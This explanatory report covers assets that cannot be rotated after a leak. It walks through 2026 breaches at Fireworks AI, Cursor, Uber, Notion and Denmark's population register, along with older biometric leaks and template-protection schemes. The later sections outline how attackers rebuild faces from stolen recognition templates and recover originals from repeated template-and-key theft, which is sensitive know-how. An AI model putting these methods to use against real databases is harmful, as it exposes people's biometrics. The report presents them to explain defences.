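# Security assets that cannot be rotated, from faces to leaked model weights

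## What makes a secret impossible to rotate?

Computer security depends heavily on secrets, such as passwords, bank card PINs and the keys that programs use to reach one another. A person or program presents the secret, and a system checks it and grants access. Secrets leak constantly through theft, carelessness and faulty software. Organisations' standard response is rotation, which means replacing a secret with a new one and making the old one stop working. The thief still has the old secret but can no longer use it to gain access.

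Some assets cannot be rotated. Nobody can issue a person with a new face or new fingertips. A manufacturer that has fixed a cryptographic key in millions of chips cannot easily change it. The files that make up a trained AI model run on any suitable computer that holds them, and a dangerous technique stays known once someone has published it. Exposing such an asset is an irreversible leak, because nobody can recall the copies or replace the asset. Even when rotation succeeds, it repairs less than people tend to assume.

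### How rotation works

Suppose a small company pays to use another firm's language model. Each request includes an API (application programming interface) key, a long random string that identifies the account to bill. An engineer accidentally pastes the key into a public code repository, and a stranger copies it.

The provider's server is the verifier here, meaning the person or system that checks a credential and accepts or rejects it. Someone first has to notice the leak, perhaps from an automatic scan of the repository or an odd bill. The company then gets a second key and installs it in every program that used the old one. Next, the provider removes the old key from its list, so that any request carrying it fails. This step is called revocation, which means making verifiers refuse a secret, whether or not a replacement exists. Last, the company reads its logs to find out what the stranger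 did while the key still worked.

Each step of a rotation can go wrong. If the provider revokes the old key before the company has installed the new one, the company's service goes down, but waiting gives the thief more time to use the old one. Some systems also issue signed tokens that a server checks without contacting the issuer, and such a token usually keeps working until it expires, even if the issuer revokes it. A thief may also have used the stolen key to create another, which replacing the original does not disable, so the repair includes checking the logs for signs of this.

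A company that stores an API key for someone else can't replace it alone. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) describes an example. On May 4, 2026, Braintrust, a startup whose software monitors AI systems, noticed suspicious activity in one of its Amazon cloud accounts. The account may have exposed secrets for connecting to AI models. Braintrust locked it, restricted access to related systems, rotated its internal credentials and opened an investigation, but it also had to ask its customers to rotate their own API keys.

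A stolen key of this kind can be worth a lot while it still works. Criminal groups resell access to language models and leave the account's owner with the bill, a practice known as LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in attacks Google's security teams described in November 2026, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Revoking the key works against this practice because the key is valuable only while the provider accepts it.

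Rotation does not protect what has already been taken, though. If the stranger downloaded the company's customer records on Monday and the provider revokes the key on Tuesday, he still has the records. Recorded internet traffic is perhaps the clearest example. An eavesdropper who cannot read an encrypted message today can store it and wait, either for someone to find a flaw in the cipher or for a quantum computer powerful enough to break the method the two sides used to agree on a key. By then they may have changed keys a thousand times, but each change protected only the messages that came after it, so the eavesdropper can still decrypt the recording.

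### Four tests for an asset

Whether rotation can help with an asset depends on whether the owner can replace it, whether a thief needs a verifier to accept it, whether anyone can get the copies back, and whether it loses value over time.

The table below includes model weights, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that an AI model learned in training. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for download, and their models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights secret and sell access through an API. The table also includes memorized text. A model sometimes retains passages from its training data, such as a private address, and a user with the right prompt can extract them.

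| Asset | Can the owner replace it? | Does a thief need a verifier? | Can anyone recall the copies? | Does its value fall with time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes, in minutes | Yes | No | Yes, to almost nothing once the owner changes it |
| National identity number | Rarely, and only through the issuing authority | For most frauds | No | Very little during the holder's life |
| Fingerprint | No | For most uses | No | Very little |
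| Key fixed in a chip | Usually only by replacing the hardware | Depends on what the key does | No | Slowly, as the devices go out of use |
| Model weights | The owner can train a new model, but the old copy still runs | No | No | Yes, as better models become available |
| Text a model has memorized | No | No | No | Depends on the text |
| Published method | No | No | No | Only if someone removes the weakness it exploits |

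The column on recalling copies has the same entry for every asset, including the password. Copying a digital file leaves the original in place, and a thief who promises to delete his copy can't prove he did. A court order may work against a known holder who has something to lose, but it won't reach anyone the holder has already sent the file to. A password is safer than a fingerprint because its owner can easily replace it and because a stolen copy is useless without a verifier, not because its copies are easier to retrieve.

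That second property divides the assets into two groups. Some secrets, such as passwords, API keys and fingerprints that unlock phones, are useful to a thief only while some verifier accepts them. This report calls them "secrets a verifier accepts". Others, such as model weights and private facts, are useful without anyone's acceptance, and the report calls them "secrets useful in themselves". Both the classification and the names are the report's own, and the names are not standard terms in security. If a stolen secret is useful only through a verifier, defenders can still change the verifier's behaviour after the leak, even if they cannot change the secret. For example, a bank can stop treating knowledge of an identity number as proof of identity, although the number stays the same for life. Defenders do not have this option when a secret is useful in itself.

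The division applies better to uses than to assets, since several assets fall on both sides. A date of birth is a private fact, but some call centres also accept it as proof of who is calling. A server that uses a chip's key to check that a device is genuine can start refusing a stolen key, but no server is involved when a thief uses the same kind of key to decrypt files already in hand.

Methods are harder to classify, but it seems better to count knowledge of a method as useful in itself and to treat patching as a separate defence, available for only some methods. A method of attacking software does resemble a secret that a verifier accepts, because a patched target rejects the attack much as a server rejects a cancelled key. But no single party controls all the targets, many owners never install the patch, and some methods, such as a way of making a toxin, have no software to patch.

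Time also affects the assets in the table differently. Stolen model weights lose commercial value as newer models overtake them, but the model remains just as capable. A year's delay may therefore remove most of the concern about a competitor benefiting from the developer's work, but it does little to reduce the risk of the model helping with something dangerous unless defenders use that year to prepare.

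### The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

A single incident can involve both kinds of secret. Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other businesses and lets them train their own versions. Intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026, when it had more than 10,000 customers.

On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's first and later bulletins. Fireworks first said that the intruder had reached settings used in customers' evaluation jobs, where a limited number of customers had stored API keys and tokens, and that it had no evidence of access to customer models, datasets or training data. On November 9, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, it reported that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited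 set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete model weights".

The November update also disclosed a second intrusion. On October 23, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later they used it to reach those machines, and more customer data was lost. Accounts differ on which intrusion led to the loss of customers' datasets and weights. The Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) attributes it to the first, while Cornelißen's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) attributes it to the second.

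According to the bulletin summarised in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), Fireworks revoked and replaced affected credentials and service accounts in bulk, withdrew permissions that were broader than necessary, and blocked the attackers from creating new credentials. The company had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25, so the loss of the credentials has something like an end date.

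A breach at Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, shows why such a date can be hard to reach. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area holding records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, that it was permitted to use for training. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* states that Fireworks exposed this key and that an attacker used it to copy the records. A small number of them contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used those credentials to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, and found archived source code, customer support conversations and more credentials, which users had sent to the support team. On October 29, the attacker used a stolen credential to place a malicious copy of another company's extension in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed up for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received it.

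Cancelling the Fireworks key alone could not have ended the attack, because the attacker already held other credentials copied from the records. Cursor rotated every exposed credential it found, starting with the riskiest, and then all the credentials in use across its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure. It sent affected customers lists of the specific keys to replace and asked the issuing services to revoke them. It last saw activity from the attacker on November 1, and it blocked that attempt. Cursor could not rotate the session records, source code or support emails, but it notified the people concerned.

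The data stolen from Uber was mostly identity data. On October 7, someone used a service provider's credentials to enter a cloud storage area that Uber had set up for the provider's work. Lilly (2026) reports in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* that the incident affected 149,346 people and that the intruder took images of driver's licences, licence numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth. Uber's notice to those affected does not name the provider, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), but the news site TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks. Within days, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Uber Driver Data Exposed in Fireworks AI Breach* that Uber had confirmed the connection.

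CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports that Uber's monitoring raised no alarm because the credentials were valid. To a verifier, a thief with a valid key looks like its owner. Fireworks detected misuse of its credentials on October 6, someone entered Uber's storage a day later, and the provider told Uber on October 9. If the same intrusion was behind both, the thief took the licences after the misuse was detected but before the credentials were revoked. David notes, however, that none of the public statements confirm a single intrusion behind the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

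Once Uber learned of the theft, it cut the provider's connections and deleted or changed the credentials, which closed the storage area to the thief, but the thief already had the licences. A licensing office may be able to replace a driver's licence number but not a date of birth. Uber offered free credit monitoring and help with fraud. According to Claims Journal, recipients had 90 days from the date of the letter to enrol. Uber had found no misuse of the data by then, which is mildly reassuring at most, given how long a name and birth date stay usable.

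Notion, a maker of workplace software, lost transcripts of customers' conversations with its AI assistant. It had used Fireworks to sort the transcripts by topic or type for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the company's timeline. On November 2, Fireworks reported a small exposure, which Notion found contained only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on November 4. On November 6, Fireworks warned that intruders might have reached customer data as well, and the final dataset included transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces.

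The deletion was sensible because it kept the data from any later intruder, but it had no effect on copies that had already been taken. An earlier safeguard had also failed. Fireworks had agreed by contract to keep none of Notion's data, but Notion discovered that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used", according to its help page, which Cornelißen quotes. A decision made before the theft did limit the harm. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where, so a reader would have to work that out from the text. Notion told affected customers to treat the material as exposed and to rotate any password or key they had pasted into a chat. Customers can cancel those passwords and keys, but the rest of the conversation stays readable to whoever has the file.

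Revoking the credentials that gave access to the dataset fragments and incomplete model weights does not affect the stolen copies, and a thief can read a dataset without anyone's permission. How useful the incomplete weights are depends on what "incomplete" means. If files are missing, the model may not run at all. If the files are a snapshot from partway through training, they may well be a working model, though a weaker one than the customer intended. 杨 reports that Fireworks suspended self-service upload and download of datasets for some of its services and moved some training jobs into an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. Those steps protect the data and weights that Fireworks still holds. Customers whose files had already been stolen received a notice describing what was taken.

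## What has happened to people whose fingerprints, faces and identity numbers were stolen?

Across several breaches, thieves have copied fingerprints, photographs of faces, genetic reports, images of Uber drivers' licences and most of a national population register. How a thief can use biometric data depends partly on its form. A raw image shows the face or fingerprint itself. A biometric template, a numerical summary that a system stores and compares with each new scan, is usually harder to reuse elsewhere. A scanned identity document combines a photograph of a face with a name, a date of birth and an official number.

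### Fingerprints, faces and document scans

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most background checks on federal employees, disclosed that intruders had copied its files on 21.5 million people. It first estimated that they had taken the fingerprints of 1.1 million people, then raised the figure to 5.6 million in September. The prints were probably images, since agencies send images to the FBI for background checks. OPM said at the time that "the ability to misuse fingerprint data is limited", but that this could change as technology improved. It offered the victims credit monitoring and identity theft insurance, which do little to address the misuse of stolen fingerprints.

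Four years later, Noam Rotem and Ran Locar, security researchers working with the website vpnMentor, found an open database belonging to BioStar 2. This system, made by the South Korean company Suprema, unlocks doors for people with an enrolled fingerprint or face. The researchers counted 27.8 million records, including facial recognition data, photographs, unencrypted passwords and more than a million fingerprint records. They reported that BioStar 2 stored the fingerprints in a form that a thief could copy. Suprema closed the database in August 2019 and said the exposure was much smaller than the press had suggested. The researchers could also edit the records, so an intruder could have attached his own fingerprint to an employee's account. That attack doesn't require a copy of anyone's fingerprint, and the system's owner can undo it by restoring the old record. Most of the people enrolled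 worked for Suprema's customers and depended on their employers for any warning.

NYC Health + Hospitals, which runs New York City's public hospitals, disclosed a breach in 2026 that affected at least 1.8 million people and included biometric data. The intruders may have taken biometrics from only some of those people.

Other large figures are counts of files. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* describes a 450-gigabyte database that the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found open on the internet in 2026. It belonged to ClarityCheck, a service that lets users identify unknown callers and check photographs, and it held 9,042,977 image files in folders labelled "faces" and "profiles". These were raw pictures of adults, teenagers and children, apparently uploaded by users. ClarityCheck closed the database soon after Fowler reported it. People often use such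 a service to check a photograph of somebody else, so many of those pictured have probably never dealt with the company, which may have no way of telling them about the exposure.

*More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) reported on September 3, 2026, that a seller was offering scans of identity documents allegedly taken from IDScan.net, whose software reads customers' documents for businesses. Five days later, *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed a breach. The confirmation does not establish how many people lost data, because several businesses may scan the same licence. McConvey expected the case to renew arguments over whether companies should store raw images. A bar checking whether a customer is old enough to drink could record the answer and delete the scan.

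### Has anyone used the stolen biometrics?

There is no publicly known case of someone using a fingerprint or face from any of these five breaches to impersonate its owner. There is no evidence that a criminal obtained the ClarityCheck pictures. TechRadar found no sign that they were for sale, but nobody outside the company can tell how long the database was open or who accessed it. However, a seller was advertising the IDScan documents.

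Copied fingerprints can be used to steal money. Indian police have arrested people who copied thumbprints from property deeds on government websites, moulded them in silicone and emptied accounts through a payment system that accepts fingerprints. A more likely explanation for the missing cases is that most fraudsters have easier options. OPM's files also contained Social Security numbers, which a thief can use from home, whereas a copied fingerprint generally has to be put on a particular scanner.

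The lack of known cases is still only weak evidence that nobody has used the data. As with the stolen credentials at Uber, a successful impostor sets off no alarm, so an investigation starts only after somebody notices missing money or goods. Espionage might never become public. A foreign intelligence service could identify an American officer travelling under another name by comparing fingerprints taken at its border with OPM's files, and neither government would have much reason to announce it.

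Investigators also struggle to trace misuse to a particular breach, because the same person's details may have leaked from an employer, a shop and a hospital. In 2018 US prosecutors said that two people in Virginia had taken out fraudulent loans with data from the OPM theft. The prosecutors then corrected the statement because they had not established where the data came from.

*Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om Det Centrale Personregister* (2014), a Danish government bill on identity numbers from Økonomi- og Indenrigsministeriet, acknowledged that police systems could not readily count identity misuse because officers usually filed it under offences such as fraud. The bill instead cited a survey of 9,582 people in 2012 and 2013. Excluding payment card misuse, about 1 percent reported misuse of their personal details or identity documents in the previous year, which suggests around 47,000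 victims nationally. The survey could not show which leak, if any, had supplied the details.

Sometimes nobody finds out whether exposed data was copied. In 2015, two unencrypted CDs with identity data on more than five million people in Denmark were sent by mistake to the Chinese visa centre in Copenhagen. According to Martin (2026), in *Data breach at Denmark’s national population register exposes 8.8 million people*, the authorities had no evidence that anyone had copied them. Copying the CDs would probably have left no trace.

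### Denmark's population register

A state can replace a stolen national identity number, unlike a fingerprint, but it rarely does. Every registered resident of Denmark has a ten-digit number from the Central Person Register (CPR) and uses it for taxes, healthcare and banking. In September 2026 somebody misused a small company's lawful access to the register to collect the names, addresses and CPR numbers of about 8.8 million people. That is more than Denmark's population of 6 million, because the register also includes people who have died or moved abroad. *Data breach at Denmark's population register exposes 8.8 million people* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the theft covered about 80 percent of the register but missed everyone who had registered for name and address protection.

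The thief found valid CPR numbers by trial and error. *‘A deeply serious incident’: Denmark’s CPR breach hits 8.8 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's account made well over 14 million lookups in ten days, an average of roughly 16 a second, and that about six in ten returned a record. Martin notes that Denmark's data protection agency described the lookups as automated searches for valid numbers. A CPR number starts with its holder's date of birth, which leaves only four digits to guess, so it was never very secret from anyone who could test guesses against the register.

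The access terms allowed companies to look up only people they had individually identified in advance, but nothing stopped the account from looking up far more. Companies pay for each lookup, and officials noticed the theft on October 2 when they went to bill the company for an enormous number. They cut off its access and called the police, who had identified no suspect by October 6. B.T.'s *1039 virksomheder har fået indskærpet sikkerhed efter CPR-læk* (2026) reports that the ministry also wrote to all 1,039 companies with access, including banks, phone companies, law firms, trade unions and insurers, to remind them of the security rules.

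On November 23 officials discovered a second intrusion, which new monitoring of lookups had stopped after 11,000 people were affected, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Endnu et CPR-læk med 11.000 personer er blevet opdaget* (2026). That was one eight-hundredth the size of the earlier loss. The government still had to decide what to do about the numbers taken in September.

### Getting a new number

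On the day the government disclosed the breach, the digitalisation minister, Christina Egelund, said it was too early to decide whether anyone would get a new CPR number, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Minister efter orientering* (2026). Existing law offers little to people whose number has only leaked. Under the 2023 text of the CPR Act, Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om Det Centrale Personregister*, the ministry assigns a new number if the old one contains an error, or if an adult who identifies as the other gender applies and confirms the request after six months. It may also do so "in special cases" if someone has used the number for identity misuse.

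Under the 2014 bill that introduced this last ground, the applicant normally had to show actual misuse on several occasions over a period of time, and had to have complained to the companies involved. A stolen wallet and a fear of fraud would not be enough. The misuse usually also had to be continuing, although the ministry could make an exception for someone with lasting distress over whether it had ended.

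Few people have met those conditions. In the year to April 2016, the ministry received 14 applications and closed 17 cases, some of them from earlier, according to Social- og Indenrigsministeriet's *Opgørelse over antallet af sager om nyt personnummer i særlige tilfælde*. It granted three new numbers and refused four. It rejected another application immediately because the number had at most become public and nobody had misused it. The other nine cases lapsed for lack of information from the applicants. A victim of the 2026 breach with no evidence of fraud would be in much the same position as the applicant the ministry rejected immediately.

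Individual cases show why a new number may not help. One successful applicant had lost a wallet, and someone had used the driving licence and health card inside to buy phones and open credit accounts. The ministry warned that the thief could still show the stolen cards wherever staff did not check further. Another applicant's own child had committed the fraud. The applicant wanted a new number even though the register links parents to children by number, so the child could have found it by requesting a copy of their own record. In a third case, the ministry refused a new number to a person whose former spouse was probably ordering phone contracts and broadband in their name. It had checked the sellers' websites and found that they asked only for a date of birth.

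The United States has similar rules. The Social Security Administration (SSA) will assign a different number to an identity theft victim who is still being harmed by use of the old one, or to someone facing harassment, abuse or danger to life. It also does this when two people share a number, when sequential numbers within a family cause confusion, and sometimes when a person has a religious objection to particular digits. A lost or stolen card is not enough without evidence of misuse. The SSA warns applicants that a new number may not solve their problems, because banks, tax authorities and credit bureaus still hold records under the old one. People with no credit history under the new number may also find it harder to borrow.

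Both countries keep the old and new numbers linked, because otherwise pensions and medical records would not follow the person. In Denmark the old number stays in the register with a pointer to its replacement, and other organisations have to update their own files. Denmark has been changing individual numbers since 1968, but in November 2024 an LGBT organisation complained that changes still caused difficulties, according to CPR-kontoret's *Offentlige og private aftagere af data fra CPR skal kunne håndtere skift* (2024).

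A better remedy is for organisations to stop accepting the identity number as proof of identity. B.T.'s *Styrelse* (2026) reports that Laila Reenberg, the director of Samsik, Denmark's civil security agency, announced on October 6, 2026 that the number could no longer be used this way. People had often given it to identify themselves when phoning a doctor or collecting prescription medicine. The agency recommended MitID (the national digital login), another two-factor system, or a one-time code sent by text message or email. Each relies on something the state or the company can replace.

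Refusing to accept a CPR number as proof of identity does more than issuing new numbers, because it protects every victim at once. A pharmacy that does this protects all its customers, including those who don't know their number leaked. A new number protects one person, and only at organisations that check whether a number is current. According to the 2014 bill, where a business makes no proper check, misuse can continue under the old number however many new ones the victim receives. If everyone got a new number, the same thousand or so companies would also receive the new numbers, and any of them could leak them again.

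In 2018 the United States began sending Medicare patients cards with a separate identifier instead of their Social Security number. Medicare can replace that identifier after a leak.

No single authority controls all the organisations that verify identity. The Danish government wrote to telecoms companies and business groups in April 2013 to ask for better identity checks. A complaint in the bill that followed was that some online shops seemed to accept a name, an address and a CPR number as sufficient proof of identity. The thief took exactly those details in 2026, and Samsik was still asking some businesses to find another way to check identity.

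### Genetic data also exposes relatives

A leak of genetic data is harder to repair than a leak of identity numbers, because most uses of genetic data do not depend on anyone accepting it as proof of identity. In 2023 intruders got into about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe, a company that analyses customers' DNA, using passwords that the customers had also used on other websites. They copied information about 6.9 million people, or nearly 500 for each account. Most of these people were exposed through a feature called DNA Relatives, which shows customers the profiles of people with matching DNA, and the other 1.4 million through a related family tree feature.

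Most victims lost profile information rather than their full genetic data. This could include a name, a birth year, a location, an ancestry report and the proportion of DNA they shared with a relative. For some of the 14,000 accounts, the intruders also saw health information based on the customer's genes. A seller then advertised lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish or Chinese ancestry. No fraud that relied on the genetic data itself is publicly known, but a list of people by ethnic origin can help someone harass them.

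23andMe reset its customers' passwords and later required a second login step, which closed the route the intruders had used, but the copied information remained accurate. It also reveals something about relatives who never bought a test, because a parent and child share half their DNA, and it will apply in part to children born after the theft. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 limits some uses by forbidding health insurers and most employers to discriminate on genetic grounds, wherever the information came from. It doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and it wouldn't stop a blackmailer.

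### What the remedies achieve

The usual first step after a breach is to notify the victims. This helps most with data they can still change, such as a password or a licence number. It also prepares them for fraudsters who sound convincing because they know private details. Denmark set up a website and a telephone hotline. Markovic reports that the ministry's main advice was never to give out passwords over the phone or by email, even to someone who knows the person's name, address and CPR number. That advice stays useful for as long as fraudsters can use the data, provided people remember it.

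Credit monitoring tells victims about new accounts or loan applications in their name, generally after the event. It can shorten a fraud but seldom prevents one, and it doesn't detect someone using a stolen face to pass an identity check outside the credit system. The monitoring is also temporary. OPM first offered three years of it to the people in its background check files, and Congress later extended it through the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on September 30. An employee who was 30 when their fingerprints were stolen could have the same fingerprints for another forty years.

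A credit freeze is probably the most useful standard American remedy against new loans in a victim's name. The victim asks each of the three national credit bureaus to withhold their credit report, and most lenders will not open an account without one. Federal law has made freezes free since 2018, and they generally last until the victim lifts them. A freeze works even if a thief has the correct Social Security number, because the lender still needs the credit report. It does not stop a false tax return, medical treatment in the victim's name or the takeover of an existing account.

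Compensation tends to go to people who can prove a loss. A 2022 settlement over the OPM breach set aside $63 million and paid at least $700 to each successful claimant, but only people who had spent or lost money because of the breach could claim. People got nothing if a foreign government held their fingerprints but they had seen no consequences so far. In 2024, 23andMe agreed to a $30 million settlement, a little over four dollars for each person exposed, with three years of monitoring. It filed for bankruptcy the following March, so the victims had to pursue their claims alongside its other creditors.

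Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act comes closer to recognising the permanent loss. If a private company mishandles people's fingerprints or face scans, they can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they need not prove any further injury. The risk of these payments gives companies a reason to collect less. But the act does not apply to government agencies such as OPM, and its definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs, so pictures like those in ClarityCheck's folders would probably not qualify on their own.

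## Can a leaked biometric be replaced or made useless?

Nobody can replace a face, but the operator of a face recognition system can replace the template, which is the set of numbers the system stores about a face, and can also ask for evidence that a copy of the face does not supply. Researchers have worked on replaceable templates since the late 1990s. A new template can cancel a stolen one, but it does not protect against a stolen photograph, and several published schemes have proved weaker than their designers believed. Asking for other evidence is more dependable because it can work even if the thief already has a copy of the face.

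### How a system matches a face

Suppose an office uses face recognition to open its front door. When an employee enrols, a camera takes a picture and a neural network converts it into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. The network's developers trained it to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The system stores the list as the employee's template. The next morning it takes a new picture, computes a new list and opens the door if the distance between the two lists is below a set threshold. Fingerprint systems work in much the same way, although their templates usually record where the ridges end and divide.

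Loosening the threshold admits more strangers and raises the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, while tightening it turns away more employees and raises the false non-match rate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for federal agencies, require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group. The volume on authentication, SP 800-63B-4, also recommends a false non-match rate below 5 percent. The earlier limit on false matches was 1 in 1,000, according to *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, from the trade publication Biometric Update.

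A website can check a password without storing the password itself. It stores a hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and compares it with the hash of whatever the user types at the next login. Changing a single character produces an unrelated hash, so the two match only if the passwords are identical. But two scans of the same finger are never identical, because the finger lands at a slightly different angle or the skin is drier. The templates made from those scans therefore have unrelated hashes, and a system that compared them would reject legitimate users.

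Ordinary encryption of the template causes a different problem. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017) notes that the system has to decrypt the template before comparing it with a new scan, so it must keep the key within reach. According to *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025), a thief who copies everything the system stores also gets the key, and the encryption then protects nothing. Some phones reduce this risk by keeping the template and the key in a separate, protected part of the processor. As far as Mai and colleagues knew in 2017, almost all face recognition vendors stored templates without any template protection.

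### Rebuilding faces from stolen templates

Some lawmakers treat templates as a safer substitute for photographs. According to *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026), Chinese rules in force since June 2025 forbid organisations to store raw face images unless the law requires it or the person separately consents, and direct them to store extracted features instead. *LBFTI* also describes a way to turn those features back into a face.

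The attacker first gets access to the recognition software, perhaps by buying the developer's kit. He runs a public collection of photographs through it and records the template for each one. He then trains a neural network on these pairs to produce a photograph from its template. He doesn't need to know how the software works internally. Once trained, the network can produce a face for every template in a stolen database.

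Researchers score such attacks by giving the rebuilt picture to a recognition system, usually with the threshold set to accept 1 stranger in 1,000. In 2017, 95 percent of the pictures that Mai and colleagues rebuilt matched the photograph used to make the template. Only 58 percent matched a different photograph of the same person, which is closer to what a thief needs to use the face at another company. In 2026, Shen, Gan and Xia reached 95 percent on that harder test, and 94 percent when the check used a recognition system they had not trained against. The two papers attacked different recognition systems, so their results aren't strictly comparable. On a collection of photographs with larger differences in age, lighting and pose, the 2026 figure fell to about 33 percent.

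Until recently the attacker also had to know which software had produced the templates. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, tested four earlier methods on templates from unfamiliar systems. The rebuilt faces matched the original photograph about 0.1 percent of the time, no more often than a random stranger's face would. They trained their own method on templates from five recognition systems, chosen to cover the main ways such networks encode faces as numbers. On six other systems, 25 to 37 percent of the rebuilt faces matched the original photograph and 15 to 17 percent matched another photograph of the same person. The experiments ran on a single gaming graphics card. A thief who doesn't know which software produced a stolen database can therefore probably still recover some usable faces from it.

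These experiments compare image files in software, without a camera or any check that a live person is in front of it, so they overstate how often a thief would get past a well-defended system. They are still good evidence that an unprotected template should be treated like a slightly blurred photograph.

### Making a new template from the same face

*Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001) proposed what researchers now call cancelable biometrics. The system distorts every scan in a repeatable way and stores only the distorted version. After a leak, the operator chooses a different distortion and enrols the person again.

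Random projection is a common way to do this. Suppose a template has four numbers and a key is two random patterns of plus and minus signs. For each pattern, the system flips the sign of every number matched with a minus, then adds up all four, so it stores two numbers instead of four. Key A is (+ + − −) and (+ − − +). If a face has the template (5, 2, −3, 4), the first pattern gives 5 + 2 + 3 − 4 = 6 and the second gives 5 − 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Key B is (− + + +) and (+ + + −), which turns the same template into −2 and 0.

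| Scan | Original numbers | Stored or compared under key A | Stored or compared under key B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee at enrolment | (5, 2, −3, 4) | (6, 10) | (−2, 0) |
| Employee the next day | (5, 1, −3, 4) | (5, 11) | (−3, −1) |
| Stranger | (−2, 4, 1, 3) | (−2, −4) | (10, 0) |

In this example, the system accepts anything less than 3 away from the stored template. Under key A, the employee's next scan is 1.4 away and the stranger's is 16 away. After a leak, the office rotates the template by switching to key B, although the employee's face is the same. The employee's scan is again 1.4 away from the new template, but the stolen template, (6, 10), is 13 away, so the system refuses it.

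If the thief also took key A, he has two equations for four unknown numbers. Infinitely many possible faces satisfy them, and any of these will open the door. One is (8, 0, 0, 2), which works until the office changes the key. If he returns and steals the second template along with key B, he has four equations, and solving them gives the employee's original numbers, (5, 2, −3, 4). In this small scheme, changing the key after each theft of both template and key eventually reveals the face.

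Practical schemes discard more information. *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) describes BioHashing, a version of random projection in which the patterns come from a random number specific to the user and each result is usually reduced to a 0 or a 1. The user can carry the random number on a card, so someone who copies the database doesn't get it. But *Deep Learning in the Field of Biometric Template Protection* (2023) acknowledges that some schemes cannot hide the original from an attacker who knows the key.

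### The requirements of ISO/IEC 24745

The international standard on protecting biometric information, ISO/IEC 24745, requires a protected template to be irreversible, renewable and unlinkable. *Privacy-preserving Multi-biometric Indexing based on Frequent Binary Patterns* (2023) explains that a template is irreversible if it is infeasible to reconstruct the original sample from it. Renewable means the operator can revoke an old template and make a new one from the same face or finger. Unlinkable means someone holding two protected templates, perhaps from a bank and a gym, can't tell whether they belong to the same person. Designers have found it hard to meet all these requirements while still recognising people accurately.

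Fuzzy commitment, an early method that Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg published in 1999, makes hashing possible by first correcting the differences between scans. It uses an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings called codewords that differ from one another in enough bits that a computer can repair one with a few errors.

Suppose the code writes each bit three times. The system picks the random secret 10, which becomes the codeword 111000, and the employee's finger gives 101100. The system compares the two bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 010100. It stores that string and a hash of the secret, and deletes the rest. The next scan, 101110, differs from the first by one bit. Comparing it with the stored string in the same way gives 111010. Taking the majority in each group of three gives 10, whose hash matches the stored one. To renew the template, the system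 picks another secret.

The basic design does not provide unlinkability. If a second company enrols the same finger with the secret 01, it stores 101011. A thief who gets both stored strings and compares them bit by bit obtains 111111, which is a valid codeword. Two unrelated strings would give a codeword only 1 time in 16 in this example, and far more rarely with the long codes used in real systems. The thief therefore learns that both records probably belong to one person. One known fix is to shuffle the bits differently in each system.

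Dodis and colleagues (2004), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, gave a general definition of such methods. A fuzzy extractor's first procedure turns a scan into a random-looking string and some public helper data. Its second procedure takes a later scan and the helper data and returns exactly the same string if the two scans are close enough. The system can then hash the string as it would a password, or use it as an encryption key. To be secure, the string must look almost perfectly random to someone who has the helper data, and this holds only if the scans were unpredictable enough.

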